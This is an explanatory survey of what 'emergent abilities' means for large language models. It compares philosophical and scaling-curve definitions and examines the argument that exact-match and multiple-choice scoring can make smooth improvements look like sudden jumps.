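# Emergent Capabilities and Autonomous Agency in AI: Definitions and Measurement

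## What researchers mean by an emergent ability

In research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, an emergent ability is one that small models lack and large models have. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered dozens of examples, and the phrase spread after that. People now use it for two different claims. One is that a model can suddenly do something, such as add three-digit numbers, that smaller models before it could not. The other is that a model is becoming an autonomous agent, roughly a system that steers towards outcomes and acts on its surroundings without a person directing it. Neither claim implies the other. A pocket calculator adds correctly without steering towards any outcome, and a robot vacuum cleaner runs unsupervised for months using abilities that nobody would call emergent.

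Even for the first claim, researchers disagree about what "emergent" means, and they use the word in at least half a dozen senses. Only some of these require a sudden change, and under the strictest, no test score could establish emergence by itself.

### Training and testing a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, the 2020 model behind many of the examples below, has 175 billion parameters. The parameters start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Programmers choose the layout of the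 network and the training procedure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they do not write in the rules of grammar or the fact that apples grow on trees, which the model learns from the text.

The loss measures how well the model predicts, and a lower loss is better. For each token the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token, and the loss is the average penalty over a large body of text. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 when *p* is 1, about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

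Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Researchers use all three quantities to measure a model's scale, but none is a complete measure on its own. For example, Wei and colleagues note that two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher, used similar compute, although Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters.

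A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models of several sizes, that predicts the loss at a given scale. In the simplest form, loss falls as a power of compute, L = aC⁻ᵇ, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. These curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude, so a laboratory can forecast a large model's loss from the losses of small ones.

Users care about tasks, though, and researchers measure performance on tasks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU combines 57 tests in subjects from law to mathematics, and BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks. Researchers usually tested models of GPT-3's generation with few-shot prompting, in which the tester writes a few solved examples, such as "212 + 345 = 557", before the new question and lets the model continue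 the text without changing its parameters. While the loss falls smoothly as compute grows, scores on some benchmarks stay at the level of guessing over a hundredfold or greater increase in compute and then climb.

### Emergence in physics and philosophy

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), traces the word "emergent" to George Henry Lewes in 1877. AI researchers mostly take the idea from a physicist. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but he rejected the "constructionist hypothesis" that anyone who knows those laws can start from them and rebuild the world. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes new concepts and research as fundamental as any other.

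His simplest example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. The nitrogen tunnels through the base about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. Averaged over both positions, the molecule has no charged end, as the symmetry of the underlying laws implies. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and at that size it no longer makes sense to expect inversion. Sugar from a living thing is a spiral with a fixed handedness. The same laws govern all these molecules, but chemists need the concept of handedness to describe sugar, though not ammonia.

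The rate falls step by step in this series, and the difference in kind lies at the far end. Anderson did write of mathematically sharp phase transitions, but he placed them in the limit of infinitely many particles, which real bodies only approach. The failure of prediction he had in mind was also different from failing to extend a curve. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before they explained it, but they had trouble getting from one level of description to the next.

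McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review covering fields from physics to sociology, separates these ideas. He calls a property emergent if the whole system has it and the parts do not. Such a property may also appear abruptly or unpredictably, but it need not. Water's density changes abruptly when it boils, yet he sees no difference in kind between liquid and gas, because changing the pressure and temperature along a suitable path turns one into the other continuously. Glasses, by contrast, develop new behaviour smoothly.

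Philosophers also distinguish between strong and weak emergence. In strong emergence, the whole has causal powers over its parts that do not come from the parts' interactions with one another. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, called this "uncomfortably like magic" and found no thriving research that used it. In Bedau's own version, weak emergence, a large-scale state of a system is emergent if it follows from the rules for the small parts, the starting conditions and outside influences, but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step.

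Bedau illustrated the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. These rules alone produce "gliders", five-cell patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, and "guns" that emit gliders. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and scatters debris over many steps. Bedau wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever was to let it run.

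Bedau meant this as a fact about the system, since even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a later paper, records critics' objection that his definition can only concern what people are able to know. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), Chalmers accepted a definition that depends on the observer, under which a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level rules. He called a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the low-level facts even in principle, and he thought consciousness was the only clear case.

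Strong emergence does not apply to language models, because a trained network only performs arithmetic, and CSET sets the notion aside for deep learning. Weak emergence is too broad, because it applies to nearly everything. People design only the basic structure and the training procedure, so every ability that a network acquires is emergent in the broad sense used in complex-systems research, as CSET says.

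Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, accepts that result. He argues that an ability belongs to the network as a whole, that no one could deduce it by studying single neurons, and that arguing over how steep a curve is misses the point. He may well be right about how the network relates to its neurons. But a definition that covers every ability of every network cannot distinguish GPT-3's addition from its spelling, and it doesn't help predict which abilities will appear at the next scale.

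### Emergence on a scaling curve

Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, applied Anderson's idea to machine learning. He used "emergence" for qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale, whether gradual or sharp, and "phase transition" for only the sharp ones. Uranium is a sharp case, since it sustains a chain reaction only when the mass is large enough, while specialisation is a more gradual one.

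The quantity that changes can also be something other than model size. In one of Steinhardt's examples, the price of a gigabyte of storage fell from over $100,000 in 1981 to around $9,000 in 1990, which helped make learning from data a workable approach to AI. His example from language models is few-shot prompting. Between 100 million and 400 million parameters, GPT-3's translation score rose from 5 to 25 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, although nobody had trained the models to learn from examples in a prompt.

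Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition from Steinhardt's and then narrowed it to a single line: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Taken alone, that line is very broad. CSET observes that it includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability. An ability that improved by one point with every doubling of model size would qualify. CSET compares this to calling professional basketball players' skills emergent because the players lacked them at age five.

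The surrounding text excludes such cases. Wei and colleagues describe a curve that stays near the level of guessing up to a critical threshold and then rises well above it. They call this a phase transition and add that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. In their abstract, they infer this unpredictability from the one-line definition with a "thus", but the definition doesn't support the inference, because extrapolation may work well if the scores of small models are already rising. The inference requires the flat stretch near the level of guessing, where there is no slope to extend, and the one-line definition doesn't mention it.

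Their paper lists the scale at which each ability appears. Some of the entries are these:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
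| TruthfulQA (answering truthfully where people often err) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Gaining from chain-of-thought prompts on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Gaining from a "scratchpad" on eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The last two rows are techniques in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues count a technique as emergent if it is useless or harmful below some scale and helpful above it.

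These thresholds are not fixed, as the paper acknowledges. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better than chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Better training data is one likely reason. Training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to work only from 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. In the scratchpad row, the most extreme case, a 40-million-parameter model trained to write out its work improves on eight-digit sums, while GPT-3 without such help needed 13 billion parameters for three-digit sums.

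Results on the Word in Context benchmark show the opposite mistake, which is to take a failure at one scale for a limit of the method. GPT-3 scored no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

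### Abilities that nobody trained for

Some researchers use the term more loosely, without reference to scale. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites papers that call numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for them. Havlík quotes a list by Rogers and Luccioni that includes a still broader definition, under which an emergent property is one the model learned from its pre-training data. This covers almost everything a newly trained model can do. Havlík also quotes a definition that uses a threshold in loss instead of model size.

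He regards the various senses as aspects of one process, but they classify actual abilities differently. GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, with only a few examples in the prompt. Nobody had trained it specifically for that test, so the ability is emergent under the looser usage. Wei and colleagues do not call it emergent, because the score rose along a smooth and predictable curve.

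The looser usage is weak because "explicitly" can be read in two ways. A language model's only training objective is to predict the next token, so on one reading every other ability is emergent. On the other, a model that learns to predict what follows "212 + 345 =" is getting explicit practice in addition, and the training text is full of sums, court opinions and analogies. Krakauer and colleagues argue for the second reading. Neural networks can approximate any function and arithmetic is a function, so perhaps the training text has in effect programmed arithmetic into the model. The more the training text covers, the less surprising any given ability becomes. Settling a particular case requires knowing what was in the training data, and outsiders usually don't.

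### A new description inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues, who work on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, want to use a much narrower definition. They would call an ability emergent only if the network succeeds at the task and there is a new, compressed description of what goes on inside it. Their example is fluid dynamics. A physicist could track the position and momentum of every molecule in a fluid, but bulk properties such as total mass and pressure are enough to predict how the fluid will behave, without any reference to the molecules. The coarse description is then said to "screen off" the fine one. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be abrupt, and an abrupt change isn't enough to establish it. For example, a program that works only once a programmer adds its last control loop goes from failure to success in one step, but that isn't emergence.

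They use the term where at least some of five conditions hold:

1. **Scaling.** More components of the same kind bring about a new internal organisation, which a simpler description captures.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly or discontinuously as some control variable passes a critical value, and the new organisation again allows a new description.
3. **Compression.** The system itself makes use of compressed representations, and works more accurately or efficiently because of them.
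4. **Novel bases.** The system finds a small internal "alphabet" of elements in which it can encode the regularities of its data.
5. **Generalisation.** What the system acquires on one task serves it on different tasks.

Only criticality involves a jump, and there too the new description is what counts.

Krakauer and colleagues set a high standard for claims of emergence in language models because of a second distinction, between knowledge-out and knowledge-in emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, simple, nearly identical parts following simple rules produce something complex. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and no one designed, trained or selected it to do so. In knowledge-in emergence, the complexity comes from a rich environment that the system has absorbed, as it does in brains, economies and language models. Training adjusts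 every parameter of a language model individually on enormous amounts of human writing, so an impressive performance may be no more than what the training put in. Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. In a flock, each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. But in that case scientists can name both the local rule and the global pattern. For language models, Krakauer and colleagues argue that outward behaviour is not enough evidence and that researchers have to examine the model's internal workings.

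Few studies have done so. The best-known candidate is OthelloGPT, a network that was trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. Scale played no part in this result. Krakauer and colleagues still hesitate to accept the example, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and because they see only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose legal moves. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard in their survey and suggest testing whether a compact circuit tracks the ability, whether interfering with the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the individual weights. They report that most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not been tested on these points.

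Krakauer and colleagues go on to distinguish emergent intelligence from emergent capability. A calculator is capable because it contains many efficient mechanisms for arithmetic, but it cannot draw an analogy between any two of them or modify one to serve a new purpose. They define intelligence as the use of compact concepts across a broad range of problems, which they summarize as "less is more". Their example is the inverse-square law, which physicists carried by analogy from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. In 2025, they judged that language models showed emergent capability at most, and that emergent intelligence was unproven. Success on harder problems would not be enough to meet their criterion, which is economy of means, because a brute-force method can also solve hard problems.

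This standard is coherent and probably the right one for a scientist who wants to understand networks, but it suits other purposes less well. CSET worries that a model could become able, without warning, to find and exploit critical software flaws. Such a model would be equally dangerous whether it relied on a collection of heuristics or an elegant internal theory of software.

### Three-digit addition under each definition

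Three-digit addition is the standard example of an emergent ability. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of these problems right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%.

| Sense of "emergent" | What it takes | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty (Anderson, McKenzie) | The whole has a property that its parts lack; for Anderson, understanding it also takes new concepts | Yes for the property, open for the concepts |
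| Strong emergence | Nobody could deduce it from the parts, even in principle | No |
| Weak emergence (Bedau) | It follows from the parts, but only by simulation | Probably |
| Quantity into quality (Steinhardt) | More scale brings a difference in kind, sharp or not | Yes |
| One-line definition (Wei and colleagues) | Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | Yes |
| Fuller description (Wei and colleagues) | Chance-level scores, then a sharp rise that small models gave no sign of | Disputed |
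| Not explicitly trained for | No one set out to teach it | Depends on "explicitly" |
| Emergent capability (Krakauer and colleagues) | A compressed internal description explains the success | Scores cannot show it |
| Emergent intelligence (Krakauer and colleagues) | Compact concepts, reused across many kinds of problem | No; one skill is not enough |

An ability such as addition probably meets Bedau's definition if the training run is treated as the system. The rule for adjusting parameters corresponds to Conway's rule, and the random starting values and the training text are the outside conditions. These determine whether the trained network can add, and nobody knows how to derive the result without carrying out the run. The ability only probably qualifies because Bedau's definition requires that no shortcut exist, including any that nobody has discovered yet. A forecast from smaller models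 would not be such a shortcut, because it is an estimate rather than a derivation.

The percentage of sums a model gets right is the wrong kind of evidence for an emergent capability, because a model could score well with or without one. Researchers have begun to find the right kind of evidence in the structures inside language models, which Berti and colleagues report include representations of arithmetic states.

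Under the one-line definition, addition clearly counts as emergent only because the definition sets no cut-off for "present". Wei and colleagues place the threshold at 13 billion parameters, where the model still gets more than nine sums in ten wrong. That is far better than guessing but too inaccurate to be useful. Most of the improvement comes between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold increase, and three data points are too few to show whether the score jumped or rose steadily over that range. The result also depends on how answers are scored. These percentages give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When researchers at Stanford instead counted how many digits a model would have to correct, the improvement with scale was smooth, according to CSET.

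## How the choice of score can create a jump

The Stanford result about counting wrong digits comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, the best-known challenge to the idea that language models acquire abilities suddenly. They argue that a model's chance of getting each token right can improve smoothly with scale while the score researchers compute from those tokens stays flat and then rises sharply. They tested models from 2020 to 2022, so their measurements are out of date, but the arithmetic still applies to any test that marks answers only right or wrong.

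### From the loss to the score

Take a family of models that share a design and differ in their number of parameters, N. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law:

loss = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative.

Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula for illustration, and any smooth fall would do. The penalty for a single token is −log *p*, so the probability of the correct token is

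*p* = exp(−loss).

If the model samples each token from its own probabilities, *p* is also the chance that it writes the correct token. This chance rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

Now choose a score. Exact match gives 1 if the whole output is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If the answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability *p* whatever happens to the others, then

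chance of an exact match ≈ *p*^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α).

Edit distance instead counts how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the right answer. For an output of the right length, the expected number is about L(1 − *p*).

| Chance of each token being right | Loss per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 5 | Wrong tokens out of 20 |
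|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1% | 1 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 12% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 36% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 82% | 0.05 | 0.2 |

A researcher whose largest model had a per-token accuracy of 0.80 would probably report that it could not do the 20-token task, although it was getting 16 tokens in 20 right. The loss roughly halves in each of the next two rows, and under a power law each halving takes the same multiple of parameters. The number of wrong tokens falls from four to two to one, while exact match rises from 1% to 12% to 36%.

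Longer answers make the curve steeper when scores are plotted against *p*. But researchers usually plot scores against the logarithm of model size, and on that plot a longer answer only moves the curve to the right. Four times as many tokens at a quarter of the loss give the same score, which is why five tokens at 0.80 and twenty at 0.95 have similar scores in the table (33% and 36%). The curve is flat at first and steep in the middle even when the answer is a single token, a point that Miranda stresses in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), an interview about the paper. With a long answer, the models that researchers have already built may all fall on the first flat part.

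Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the model only has to pick an option. BIG-Bench's multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option more probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has two options, and successively larger models give the right one a probability of 0.30, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. The grades are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, goes from 0.49 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24, where lower is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden quantity grows steadily with the logarithm of scale and the score shows only whether it has passed a threshold. A whole test jumps this way only if many of its questions cross their thresholds at about the same scale; if the scales vary widely, the average climbs gradually.

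Averages can also mislead by hiding opposite trends. Zhao notes that a test may mix easy questions, on which models get worse for a while, with hard ones, on which they improve. If four successive models score 60, 50, 40 and 40% on the easy half and 0, 10, 20 and 50% on the hard half, the overall score stays at 30% for the first three models and then jumps to 45% for the fourth.

### Too few questions and too few models

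Schaeffer and colleagues name two further causes. One is resolution, the smallest difference that a test can detect. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. A model with a true success rate of 1.15%, as in the top row of the table for 20 tokens, would score zero about three times in ten. A model that gets half its tokens right would produce about one exact match per million 20-token questions. Some real tests were much smaller. The BIG-Bench task on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues counted as emergent, had 32 questions.

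In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured low success rates without writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer the same question until it succeeds, up to 100,000 times, and divides the successes by the attempts. They tried it on Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task of naming films from emoji that researchers had cited as emergent. A model with 2.4 billion parameters succeeded about 0.26% of the time, which an ordinary test could easily record as zero. Across their tasks, smaller models had success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with model size. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, which hides such small differences.

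Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested a family of models on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and found no usable signal below about 10²² FLOP of training compute. When the prompt included a worked solution with half of its words masked, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%.

The remaining cause is a shortage of large models, which also made it unclear whether performance on three-digit addition had jumped. Schaeffer and colleagues could test no GPT-3 models between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and the Gopher family had none between 7.1 and 280 billion.

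Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, replies to critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He grants that a dense enough series of models might show a smooth rise, but answers that the flat stretch before it would remain and would still give no warning of the rise. He also responds to the complaint that a logarithmic axis creates the jumps. When he replotted the arithmetic scores on a linear axis, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. This rules out the axis as the cause, but a spike between two neighbouring models could still come from the choice of score.

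### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the GPT-3 family, including its instruction-trained InstructGPT versions, because outsiders could query it. In March 2023 OpenAI offered four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance instead, performance improved smoothly with size.

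Next they went back to exact match and generated more questions. Every model in the family, including the smallest, now scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the two formulas predict.

Because the outputs stayed the same, only the score can explain the difference between the two curves. But the test used only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so it can't show whether progress was smooth between those two sizes. The test therefore has the same shortage of large models that the paper describes. The finding that small models were above chance all along is firmer than the finding of smooth progress, because it doesn't depend on that gap.

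Other companies' models were closed to outsiders, so for the second test Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly in a model family, it should do so under every reasonable score. To search for jumps, they used a formula from BIG-Bench's creators. For models in order of size, with scores y₁, y₂ and so on:

emergence score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √median[(yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²]

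The sign is positive if the model with the highest score is larger than the model with the lowest. The denominator is the median size of the steps from one model to the next. A family that scores 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% gets 80/20 = 4. A family that scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80% gets 80/1 = 80, because the one big step doesn't affect the median. BIG-Bench's creators called this measure "breakthroughness" and, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) explains, paired it with "linearity", which uses the root mean square of the steps instead of the median. The steady family's linearity is also 4, but the other family's is only about 2.

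BIG-Bench had 39 preferred scores, and at most 5 of them showed possible jumps. The formula can only flag candidates, because it also gives a high value to a small rise after a very flat stretch. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also checked Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities. The abilities on it appeared under only 4 of the 39 scores, and more than 92% of them appeared under just two, multiple-choice grade and exact match. The strength of this evidence depends on how many BIG-Bench results used those two scores. Google's LaMDA models allowed a more direct test because their outputs were public. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared.

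They also suggested that some jumps could be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but those figures multiply to about 88,000. Even so, anyone who searches that many curves should expect some to jump by chance.

The third test ran the argument in reverse. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities in image models, so they set out to produce some by changing the score:

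- They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off jumped.
- Networks that read handwritten digits improved steadily one digit at a time. When the researchers gave credit only for getting every digit in a group right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.
- Transformers, the type of network behind language models, gave the same result on handwritten characters from many alphabets when they had to label a whole sequence correctly.

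These experiments show that a score alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. The paper doesn't claim that it always did. Its limitations section says that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only "some previously claimed emergent abilities" appear to be mirages. The university's publicity went further. An article from Stanford HAI, its institute for human-centred AI, has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", a claim that the three tests don't support.

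### An incomplete explanation

Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact match on long answers may disguise gradual improvement as emergence. They also plotted the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score had jumped, and found that the loss was already improving among small models whose scores had not. They nevertheless called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model chooses among options and does not have to match a long string. On three tasks that required written answers, performance also jumped under every score that BIG-Bench provided, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which all reward partly correct text.

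Schaeffer and colleagues answer most of this. Classification tasks use multiple-choice grade, which has its own threshold. BLEU and ROUGE can also change sharply, even though they give partial credit. BLEU compares single words, pairs, triples and runs of four with the reference text and multiplies the results, so one zero makes the whole score zero. A three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly can score 0 because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. Their appendix on how scores behave does not cover BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge similarity.

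So a score can give partial credit without being smooth, and the original paper's evidence from BLEU and ROUGE is weaker than it looked. The broader judgement that the explanation is incomplete has held up better. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also observed sharp changes under continuous scores.

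### Tokens that fail together

Raising *p* to the power L is correct only if errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that these errors are not independent, but they defend the formula as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts on three newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using eight repetitive tasks such as adding long numbers and reversing lists. The independent-error formula, *p*^L, fitted the results poorly. In most cases a different curve fitted well. It stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls as a power of the length, which is slower than the exponential fall of *p*^L. They suggest that small errors in how the model attends to its input are correlated and build up until they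 cross a threshold. Unlike GPT-3, these models write out long reasoning before they answer, so the result doesn't show that the formula was equally wrong for GPT-3.

Tokens also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most of the risk of error comes from a few key tokens, and that the rest are easy to predict from context. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) studies long additions, where what it calls "close carries" occur in about a fifth of the columns. It finds that in some models a mistake at one close carry is independent of mistakes at the others. For those models the formula may still work if L counts only the difficult columns.

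Exact match depends heavily on how errors are spread across the tokens. If a 20-token answer has four hard tokens, each with a 0.8 chance of being right, and 16 that the model never misses, exact match is 41%. If all 20 tokens are hard, it is 1%. In the extreme case where all the tokens are right or wrong together, exact match equals *p*, the chance that any one token is right. Answer length then does not make the rise in exact match any steeper, so a sudden rise would have to come from a sudden rise in *p*.

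Hu and colleagues found a further departure from the formula. If the formula holds, a plot of log(−log(accuracy)) against log N is a straight line. They got nearly straight lines for Emoji Movie, for a task about dates and for writing code. They also proved that if a task has several steps that each follow the power law but improve at different rates, the line bends toward slower progress, because the hardest step increasingly limits overall accuracy. But on five of eight tasks in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, progress accelerated with size, which multiplying such steps cannot produce. The evidence is limited, since the models had at most 2.4 billion parameters and each task had only 20 questions, but it counts against *p*^L as a general explanation.

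### Whether near misses should count

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* uses the sum 100 + 278 to argue for partial credit. An answer of 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34, yet exact match gives both zero. Miranda compares partial credit to the marking of school exams, where a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks.

Wei disagrees. A person who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants only 38, and he thinks any rule for rewarding 37 would be arbitrary. Edit distance partly supports his view, because it counts wrong digits but ignores how far off each one is. For 100 + 278, if each digit is a token, it gives 376 and 978 the same score, although 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600.

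*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, uses the analogy of an athlete in training. The height she can jump increases gradually, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. Many real tasks have a similar threshold for success. A computer program with one wrong line may not run, and an agent may have to get every action in a long chain right.

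A jump of this kind is not evidence that anything inside the network changed abruptly. Even when the choice of score explains the jump, it still matters to anyone who wants to use the model or fears its misuse, because a system that completes a task 82% of the time can do things that one with a 1% success rate cannot. Hu and colleagues similarly object that a smooth curve for some other quantity does not explain the sudden rise in exact match, which is what they want to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accept that the best score may depend on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people's judgements have thresholds.

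### Smooth curves found afterwards

In their 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues also call the improvement predictable, but their tests don't establish this. They drew the smooth curves for GPT-3 through the results of all four models, including the largest. A forecast would have used only the smaller models, with the score fixed in advance. Someone who already knows where a jump occurs can try different scores until the curve looks smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the same kind of searching produced some claims of emergence. This criticism doesn't apply to their own arithmetic test, because they had derived that edit distance should change smoothly, but it does apply to any general claim that the right score makes jumps predictable. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to tell which scores will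 jump, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

Even if researchers could forecast the loss reliably, they would still need a way to predict the success rate from it. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth substitute metric could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. In his own 2022 data, the loss improved early, but this did not make it possible to predict where the score would take off. For addition, the formula *p*^L at least suggests a link, because the number of digits in the answer is known and all of them must be right. Finding a flaw in a piece of software has no such known list of parts. Windows on Theory argues that, for many real tasks, people may not know how to break the task into simpler, predictable components until they have solved it. Researchers have since begun to fit continuous scores on small models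 to forecast the performance of larger ones, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes several of these attempts.

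## Jumps that remain when the score is continuous

Several experiments have found jumps that remain when the score is continuous, so scoring rules do not produce every jump. In some of these experiments, the probability a model assigns to the right answer stays near zero for much of training and then rises sharply. Researchers have traced a few of these rises to particular parts of the network. However, most of the models are small, and the abilities are simple.

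### A bend at a particular loss

Model size is a poor basis for comparing models trained on different amounts of text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares them by their loss instead. The researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. All the models had the same architecture and tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The researchers tested them on 12 datasets, ranging from general knowledge to maths word problems.

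Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve datasets, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the maths problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. If a score of 0 stands for guessing, then

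score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. For models trained on a fixed amount of text, a scaling law gives L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the loss that no increase in size removes. Putting the two together turns the threshold in loss into a threshold in size:

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

A smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one, which helps explain why the parameter thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed keep moving. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

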